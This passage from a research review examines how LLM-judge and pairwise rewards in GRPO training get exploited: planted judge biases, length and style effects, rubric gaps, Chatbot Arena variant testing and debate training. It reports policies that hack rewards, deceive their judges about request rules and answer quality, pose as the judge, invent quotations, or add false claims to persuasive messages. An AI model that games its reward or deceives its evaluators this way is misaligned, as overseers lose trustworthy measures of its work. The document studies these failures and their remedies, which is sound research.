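| R | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.550 | +1.34 |
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.483 | −0.45 |

The preferences contain no cycle, but the third-best answer, R, has the highest win rate, and the second-best, Q, has the lowest. None of the other three answers would beat a policy that always wrote R.

The remedies for noise make this worse. In a single match, R beats Q 57 percent of the time, so a short tournament often ranks the pair correctly by chance. With a majority of 101 votes, R wins about 93 percent of the time. A round robin repeated often enough converges on the win rates in the table. Deleting a result to break a chance cycle also tends to restore the judge's order.

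For style to steer training like this, four things have to be true:

1. The judge consistently favours some feature other than quality.
2. The answers in a group differ in that feature.
3. The policy can learn the feature more easily than it can learn to write better answers.
4. Matches are close enough for the feature to decide them.

The style bonus changes more results when the two answers are close in quality, because quality and style add on the log-odds scale. Suppose the better answer leads by 0.2 in quality and its opponent has the style bonus of 0.5. The better answer's log-odds of winning are then −0.3, so it loses 57 percent of matches, compared with 45 percent without the bonus. If it leads by 2, its log-odds are 1.5 and it loses 18 percent, compared with 12 percent without the bonus.

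Training tends to produce close matches, because the policy stops writing its worst answers. If half the answers in a group have the summary, whatever their quality, the bonus adds 0.0625 to the variance of the log-strengths. That is 6 percent of the total variance when quality has a standard deviation of 1, but 86 percent when that standard deviation has shrunk to 0.1. GRPO then scales the small remaining differences up to a full-sized update.

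A feature like the summary no longer helps an answer win once every answer has it, although an answer without it will still lose. Length is more dangerous because an answer can nearly always be longer than the others in its group.

### Which features judges favour

Judges have consistent preferences, but they don't all share the same ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions of them. A Llama judge and two others preferred the longer versions, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge correctly picked the longer one at least 88 percent of the time. So a developer can't assume that a judge favors longer answers, or that choosing one is a mistake.

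Some biases do no harm in training because all the answers being compared share the feature that shifts the score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores varied a lot with the language of the answer, but the judges still told good answers from bad ones accurately in every language. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, which are usually all in one language, so subtracting the group's average score removes any bonus for the language.

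A feature can also be too rare to matter. If one answer in a thousand has it, only 0.8 percent of groups of eight contain such an answer, and the policy learns nothing about the feature from the other groups.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding biases to a judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, in eight runs. Each answer's reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed output format. The judges scored each answer alone, but GRPO still depends on how the rewards within a group of answers differ.

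In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The exceptions were blessing phrases in the instruction-following tasks and the fixed format in the health answers, which the researchers suspect were too rare there for the policy to discover.

### How a feature spreads

The table shows when exploitation began in the other six runs. The odds ratio, taken from the first 60 steps, is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers.

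| task | rewarded feature | odds ratio | step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| instructions | fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| health | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| health | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| health | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

In both tasks, the higher a feature's odds ratio, the sooner the policy began to exploit it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training reinforcing a feature along with the quality it accompanies. But there were only six runs, so the features' initial frequency might explain the order equally well.

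After exploitation began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed format. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the fixed format 66 percent of the time and the other three 95 to 100 percent of the time. The fixed format's frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. How easily the policy can write a feature therefore seems to matter more than the size of the bonus.

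Quality is usually harder to learn than self-praise, because better answers to different prompts may need different knowledge. Self-praise fits any prompt, so every group pushes the policy in the same direction. Yang and colleagues argue similarly that policies in their tournaments learn to satisfy the easy or stylistic criteria first, but they don't test this.

The planted biases made the model worse. On a benchmark of health questions, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such damage could go undetected on a pairwise benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favored what the policy had learned, though a two-point gap between single runs could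 also be due to chance.

### What happens in close matches

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style matters more when answers are close. They adapted 400 prompts from the IFEval benchmark so that each had three formatting instructions that a simple program could check. For each prompt, they compared an answer that followed all three instructions with answers that broke one, two or three. They then rewrote only the faulty answers in a more assertive tone.

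Before the rewriting, the judges generally picked the correct answer, especially when the other was badly wrong. Afterwards, their accuracy in pairwise comparisons fell sharply, most of all when the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions. The log-odds calculation predicts this pattern. The judges had been told to assess only the formatting and ignore length, so asking a judge to disregard style isn't a reliable remedy.

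Judges also pick winners when their own scores barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yet on about three questions in ten, the same answer won all 50 comparisons. A stable preference for some feature of style could explain this, but so could a small difference in quality that the scores were too coarse to show.

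### Are comparisons easier to sway than scores?

*Writing-Zero* reports the most encouraging result for pairwise training. The team trained the same base model separately with its pairwise judge and with a scoring model, then measured the answers' length and how much of them was needless explanation or self-praise.

| training | average length | average length of explanation and self-praise |
|---|---|---|
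| pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 |
| scoring model | 1,872 | 417 |

The policy trained on scores also began to write gibberish early in the run. It still got 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than the pairwise policy's 8.29, so the benchmark had the same weakness as the reward.

The difference may not come from pairwise judging, because the two runs also differed in other ways. The pairwise judge wrote out criteria and a critique before deciding, while the scoring model gave only a number. The pairwise run also used BRPO, whose rewards are +1 or −1, while the other run used GRPO, which gives an answer with an extreme score a larger advantage. The pairwise judge's accuracy can't explain the difference, since the scoring model agreed with human preferences more often.

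People compared only another pair of policies, which started from a model already trained on example answers. On 166 prompts, they preferred the pairwise policy's text 28 times and the score-trained policy's text 18 times, and judged the two equal 120 times. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur about 18 percent of the time. The pairwise policy clearly beat its starting model, 47 to 13, so the training worked, but the human judgments provide little evidence that training on comparisons worked better than training on scores.

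Tripathi and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons are easier to sway than scores given to single answers. They took pairs of answers and rewrote the one the judge had rejected, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. With pairwise judging, the judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases. When it scored each answer alone, the order changed in only 9 percent. The four judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap was similar for all four.

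On the formatting prompts, they also compared two answers that both followed every instruction. When judges scored the answers separately, the scores matched 85 to 93 percent of the time. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, even though the instructions allowed one. In training, identical scores would produce no update, while picking a winner between equal answers would reward whatever else differs.

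This is good evidence that style sways comparisons, but a judge can also resist style because it barely distinguishes between answers at all. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a judge score answers from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 values and gave two answers the same score 67 percent of the time. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison almost always produced a winner and recovered differences that the scores had hidden.

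The differences that individual scores hide can be stylistic. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, found that making a recording louder didn't change one judge's scores, but that the judge preferred the louder version in 59 percent of direct comparisons. Developers turned to comparisons to separate answers with nearly equal scores, but a small bonus for style can decide the match between such answers.

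Scores lose much of their benefit unless style leaves them exactly the same, because GRPO can turn a difference of a hundredth of a point into a full-sized update.

The two results can both be right. Tripathi and colleagues changed one answer at a time, did no training, and recorded the judge's choice without asking it to reason first, while the *Writing-Zero* judge reasoned at length. Settling the question would require training two policies with the same judge, the same reasoning and the same update rule, changing only whether the judge sees one answer or two, and then having people read the policies' outputs.

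### Subtracting the style bonus

If a developer knows which feature the judge favours, statistics can estimate the bonus and remove it. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for a public leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. The leaderboard's ratings came from a Bradley-Terry fit, and they added terms for style to it. With length as the only feature, the model is

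log-odds of a over b = (strength of a − strength of b) + γ · (length of a − length of b) / (length of a + length of b)

The fit estimates γ together with the strengths. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, 500 words against 520 counts as a tiny difference and 20 against 40 as a large one. The full version also counted headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With all these terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

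AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates come from a similar correction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that the benchmark's developers at first left length uncorrected because people showed similar biases. Style and quality aren't always separate, since length isn't an exploit if readers really do want the longer answer.

A training program could estimate the bonus γ from its own matches. Suppose a step includes 2,048 close matches, and in half of them only one of the two answers has the summary. The standard error of the estimate would then be about 0.06, small enough to detect a bonus of 0.5. Subtracting the estimated bonus would put P, Q, R and S back in the right order.

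The estimate is right only if the feature is unrelated to quality. Suppose longer answers to a prompt are truly better by 0.3, and the judge adds a further 0.5 for length. The regression uses only how often longer answers win, so it would estimate a bonus of 0.8, and subtracting that would remove the real improvement too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a reasoning question, where a written-out explanation makes an answer both longer and better. They suggest randomised trials, in which researchers would change only the length.

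The regression also corrects only for the features it includes. LMArena's follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone after newer models on the leaderboard had become more expressive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 then fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, on another leaderboard, also corrects for how long an answer takes to load. Each of these features had been affecting ratings before it was corrected for, and training on such ratings would reward a policy for exploiting any that remain uncorrected.

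### Charging for length

NVIDIA used a simpler correction in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which makes length cost something. It doesn't estimate how much the judge likes length. The program measures each answer's length within its group of 16 and gives it

w = 1 − (its length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

The program scores the answers in each group by length, from 1 for the shortest to 0 for the longest. It scores the model's private reasoning and the final answer separately, subtracts the group average from each score, and adds half of each result to the reward, which is an average of marks from 1 to 5. The answer with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 if its marks are in the top fifth of the group, and so does the one with the shortest final text. This condition keeps the policy from getting the extra bonus for short, bad answers.

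With this control, verbosity fell by 30 percent during training without a loss of accuracy.

The NVIDIA team says that the rapid growth in length without the control was "different from reward hacking", because most of it was in the private reasoning and the judge saw only the final answer. The distinction is sound, since a judge can't favour a feature it never sees. Longer reasoning could only win matches by changing the final answer, perhaps for the better. The team objected to the growth because everyday requests rarely need so much reasoning. But some of the growth was in the final answer, where a judge exploit is possible, and the program penalises length there just as much.

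The length penalty depends on how an answer's length ranks in its group, not on how much the lengths differ. If every final answer has between 500 and 510 words, the longest still loses half a mark relative to the shortest. An answer that is shortest in both parts and has top marks can gain two marks on one that is longest in both, which is half the range of the scale. The team chose these amounts without deriving them from the judge's preferences. With a judge that already prefers short answers, as Claude did in *Judging the Judges*, the same penalty would add to the bias. It also doesn't correct a judge's preference for confident summaries or flattery among answers of the same length.

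Other methods use only comparisons between answers that are similar in the feature. SERL, described earlier, ignores a verdict if the two answers differ too much in length. This avoids having to set a penalty for length, but it works only for features that a program can measure.

### Judging one criterion at a time

A judge that gives one overall verdict can let a confident tone outweigh everything else. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the judge decide each criterion separately.

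1. Before training, a language model writes three to five criteria for each prompt and gives each an importance from 1 to 3.
2. The policy writes eight answers. For each pair and each criterion, the judge picks a winner or declares a tie. Its instructions say that length and formatting don't count unless the criterion is about them.
3. The program puts the win rates in a table with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion.
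4. It weights the criteria by their stated importance, by how much the answers' win rates vary, and by how little each column resembles the others.
5. It combines the highest values in each column into an ideal answer and the lowest into a worst one. An answer's reward is its distance from the worst, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and from the ideal.

If style sways the judge on only one of four equally weighted criteria, it has roughly a quarter of the influence it would have if it swayed all four. This depends on the judge keeping the criteria separate, and the paper's worked example gives reason to doubt that it does. The prompt is a request for a love poem, and one criterion is that the answer is an original poem and not prose, advice or explanation. The paper describes all eight answers as poems, so most matches on this criterion should have been ties, with win rates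 near 0.5, but the win rates ranged from 0.29 to 0.89.

Some of the poems may have come with unwanted commentary, which would count against them. But the answers that did well on this criterion also tended to do well on the other three, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the columns. Either the best poems were better in every way, or the judge's general impression affected every verdict. The weighting can't correct for a general impression. It gives less weight to a column that resembles the others, but if style affects all the columns equally, their relative weights stay the same.

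A Qwen3-8B policy trained with MatrixReward averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks. The best reward based on overall comparisons, RRC's win rates, reached 61.79. The best existing method that scores each answer alone reached 57.42, and a version of MatrixReward that builds its table from such scores reached 57.86. MatrixReward also beat the win rates by 1.8 points with an older 7-billion-parameter model, which makes it less likely that its lead with Qwen3-8B was luck.

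These numbers don't show whether the method makes policies exploit the judge less, because the same model judged the training and all four benchmarks. A policy that had learned which style that judge prefers would score higher on all four. Shen and colleagues warn that policies trained this way may inherit the judge's biases or favour superficial properties over factual accuracy.

The separate verdicts also take 112 calls to the judge for each group instead of 28. Asking about all the criteria in a single call per pair brought the number back down to 28, with an average score of 62.23.

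### Features that nobody has named

Criteria written in advance can omit qualities that the policy then learns to neglect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A capable judge scored each answer on its own against detailed criteria. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

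The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

The training judge had mostly applied the criteria correctly, so a better judge wouldn't have solved the problem. About 90 percent of the criteria's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted material. During training, answers met more of the rewarding criteria (42.5 percent, up from 27.6) and slightly fewer of the penalising ones. Listing what a medical answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. MatrixReward has the same weakness,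 since comparing answers on a criterion doesn't add missing criteria.

A second judge can reveal an exploit that no one has identified. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps on unfamiliar prompts, once with the training judge and once with a stronger model from another family. If the training judge simply gives higher scores, the gap between the two scores stays constant. A growing gap suggests that the policy is learning something that only the training judge rewards. A developer using matchup rewards could instead compare the policy's win rates against a fixed opponent under each judge. The check fails for any feature that both judges reward, and in *Judging the Judges* three different models all favored longer responses.

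Wang and colleagues built an agent to look for unknown exploits in training logs. It reads a run's answers and overall scores without being told which feature earns the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed and counts how often the suspected feature appears. The best version found the exploit in all six runs, and each time its estimate of when the exploit began was within six steps of the researchers' own range. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six, because a single answer with a blessing or some self-praise can look normal.

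Each of those runs had one planted feature that a program could count once the agent had guessed it. Ordinary judges have many overlapping preferences, and an increase in length or confidence may come with a real improvement. The agent would struggle even more with a policy that had learned to deceive its judge about the facts.

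## What policies trained to win have learned to do

In one experiment a policy learned to deceive its judge without anyone planting a bias for it to find. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, wanted to know whether judges that reason before deciding give better training rewards. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who delete results to break cycles.)

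### Small judges that copied a large one

The team treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained small Qwen3 judges to give the same scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others also learned to copy the large model's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training policies with GRPO, with eight answers per prompt and up to 1,200 steps. To check progress, the team had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

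Policies trained by judges that didn't reason learned ordinary reward hacking. Most ended up with the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it.

With the judges that had copied the reasoning, the policy's scores from both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. The policy had learned to mislead the judge about which rules applied to the request and how good the answer was, and it did so consistently in the 100 or so answers that the researchers read. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but it still misled gpt-oss-120b.

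The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to those of Gemini-2.0-flash 89.6 percent of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. Grading with a second judge, the suggested check for unknown exploits, would therefore not have revealed this one. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. Policies trained from two other starting models also scored lower on the benchmark.

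A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, didn't predict what would happen in training.

| small judge | agreement | policy's marks from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| the same, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasons but never copied the large model's reasoning | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
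| 4 billion, copied the reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8 billion, copied the reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

A small judge that copies a large one's reasoning probably copies its blind spots too, so a trick that works on the small judge also works on the large one. If so, the last two judges didn't give better rewards than the first three in any way that matters to users. They led to an exploit that also worked on gpt-oss-120b, whereas the exploits from the first three did not.

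### Did comparing answers help?

Those runs used scores, but Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with judges that picked the better of two answers, using each answer's win rate against the other seven as its reward. As before, the judge without reasoning produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly, and the judge with reasoning produced one that deceived gpt-oss-120b. Training took about six times as long as with scores.

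The table shows how the two deceptive policies did on Arena-Hard, with and without the benchmark's correction for style.

| reward | creative writing | hard prompts | creative writing, uncorrected | hard prompts, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scores | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| win rates | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |

The format made no difference to whether the policy learned to deceive, but the policy trained on win rates did far better on the hard prompts. Arena-Hard also compares two answers, so this policy was trained on the same kind of comparison that the benchmark uses. But the pairwise judge was twice the size of the other judge, and there was only one pairwise run, so the results can't separate the effect of the format from that of the judge.

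The style correction took 8 to 11 points off the win-rate policy, which still finished just behind o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

No human readers graded these policies, but reading a few answers was enough to find the problem.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for a less obvious kind of damage. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories, respectively. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories who chose between them. The model then trained on the message the majority preferred. In the version shown here, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

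El and Zou trained each model for one pass through 1,024 items, then compared it with its untrained version on 1,024 new ones. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| task and model | wins against the untrained model, percent | false messages before, percent | false messages after, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
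| elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, so the rise in social media disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 percent appears as a 188.6 percent increase. It also pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation from Qwen, which was trained by a different method.

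Most of the changes are small enough to be luck. The rises in sales amount to three or four messages out of 1,024. The rises in elections are 14 and 16 messages, little more than one standard error. The uncertainties in the paper cover only repeated checks of the same messages. Qwen's false posts on social media rose from about 17 to 49, which is too large an increase to be luck, but Llama's became less common.

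El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose again on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The false claims can't account for most of the gains. Even if every additional false message had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, that would explain only 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales and 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. More likely, audiences reward vivid, specific writing, and a model that adds more specifics sometimes invents them. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

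People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), almost exactly the simulated result. But neither the people nor the simulated customers could check a pitch against the product. El and Zou suggest that real users who know more might punish invented claims.

### Chatbot Arena as a target

Voters on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard, don't know which two models they are comparing. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the announcement's small print attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one anyone could download.

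LMArena responded within days with a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the entry's matches and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge.

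The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth with the leaderboard's style correction applied. Length and formatting therefore explain only part of its success. Emoji and an enthusiastic tone, which LMArena corrected for later, may explain more. Meta hasn't published how it trained this version, so we can't tell whether Meta trained it on votes like the Arena's or picked a variant that voters liked.

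Picking among variants can raise a rating without further training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google ten in the first three months of 2025. Providers didn't have to publish the results of variants they dropped. To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models rated between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

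The two ratings were within the normal margin of error, as LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but a provider that publishes only the higher one benefits from that error. Each copy's rating had a standard error of roughly 10 points. If a provider tested 27 identical variants with that standard error, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

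In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, private testing raised the best rating by as much as 100 points. LMArena objected that the size of this effect depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. The 11-point figure is plausible, because a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high.

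New votes remove the part of a variant's lead that came from luck, but if one of 27 variants is more flattering than the rest and voters reward that, its lead will last. LMArena considers it good that private testing helps providers find their best models, and it is if voters choose the better answers. But trying many variants and keeping the winner is also a slow way of training on a matchup reward, with the voters as the judge.

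The other main complaint was uneven sampling. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of all matches, while no model from Reka, a small startup, exceeded 3.3 percent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any provider may test variants. More matches make a rating more precise but not higher. However, they give a provider that runs its own model more data, because it sees every question visitors send to the model.

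Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0 to 70 percent lifted the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but had little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model's ranking on the Arena itself would improve.

### When the opponent can answer back

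In all these cases, the rival was just another answer or message that could look better but couldn't point out what was wrong with the winner. In *debate*, a training method proposed in 2018, the opponent's job is to point out such flaws.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate copies of itself about short stories. One copy defended the right answer to a question and the other a tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech, read the opponent's, and then gave a second. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The training signal was the judge's confidence in the model's side, whether or not that side was right.

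Training raised the debater's win rate against its other checkpoints from 31 to 67 percent and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions. Training another model to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent didn't make the judge more accurate. After training, the debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story, while the model without an opponent quoted 70 percent fewer and repeated itself.

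However, most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both sides, and rebuttal added little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77 percent of the time after debates, 75 percent after reading speeches for both answers by models that had never seen each other's arguments, and 68 percent after reading a speech for only one answer. The test had only two rounds of training and covered only reading comprehension.

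Two years later, Google DeepMind ran a longer test. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the policy writes a solution and its reward is the share of eight votes that accept the answer. In the debate version, the same policy also plays a critic who attacks the solution, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

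Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. Less than a third of the way through the run, about 90 percent of its solutions contained remarks posing as the judge's or the critic's own. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The gap between the peaks with and without a critic is small, and the researchers admit that their statistics overstate its certainty. The absence of a decline with a critic is clear and matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

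In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations and errors, which the judge often accepted. Letting the policy reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a plain matchup reward, with the judge choosing between two solutions to the same problem. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, with the same number of judgments. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge spot a wrong one. The run was preliminary, but it is the most direct evidence here on whether a rival makes the judge harder to exploit without arguing against the other solution.

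Other results on debate are mixed. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy in mathematics rose, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites that experiment and calls the exploitation of judges an open challenge. Elasky and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that, without training, debate helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a test on just ten coding questions, picking the judge's favorite of 20 solutions lowered accuracy, but adding a critic reversed the effect.

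### Opponents, facts and time

Three differences could explain why some of these policies got worse as they won more and others didn't.

| experiment | could the opponent expose a false claim? | could the judge check? | length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| judges copying gpt-oss-120b | no | yes, against the user's request and its own instructions | up to 1,200 steps |
| simulated customers and voters | no | no | about 64 updates |
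| debates about stories | yes | only through quotations | two rounds |
| mathematics, no critic | no | yes, by solving the problem | until accuracy fell |
| mathematics, with a critic | yes | yes, by solving the problem | as long or longer |

The mathematics experiment gives the best evidence of the opponent's role, because it added only a critic and kept the task and the judge the same. It suggests that a critic helps, at least when answers are either right or wrong. Nobody has shown the same for stories or travel plans, where a critic can always find something to object to.

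A policy can fool a judge even when the judge is able to check its claims. The judge in the mathematics experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems, yet the policy trained without a critic still fooled it. As that policy trained, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. GPT-4.1 could read the user's request but still tended to accept the win-rate policy's false claims about what the request required.

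A good result is less reassuring after a short training run. Training on the debates about stories and the contests for customers and voters may have ended before the model could find a better way to win. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a developer who stopped after 600 steps would have seen only slow, steady progress.
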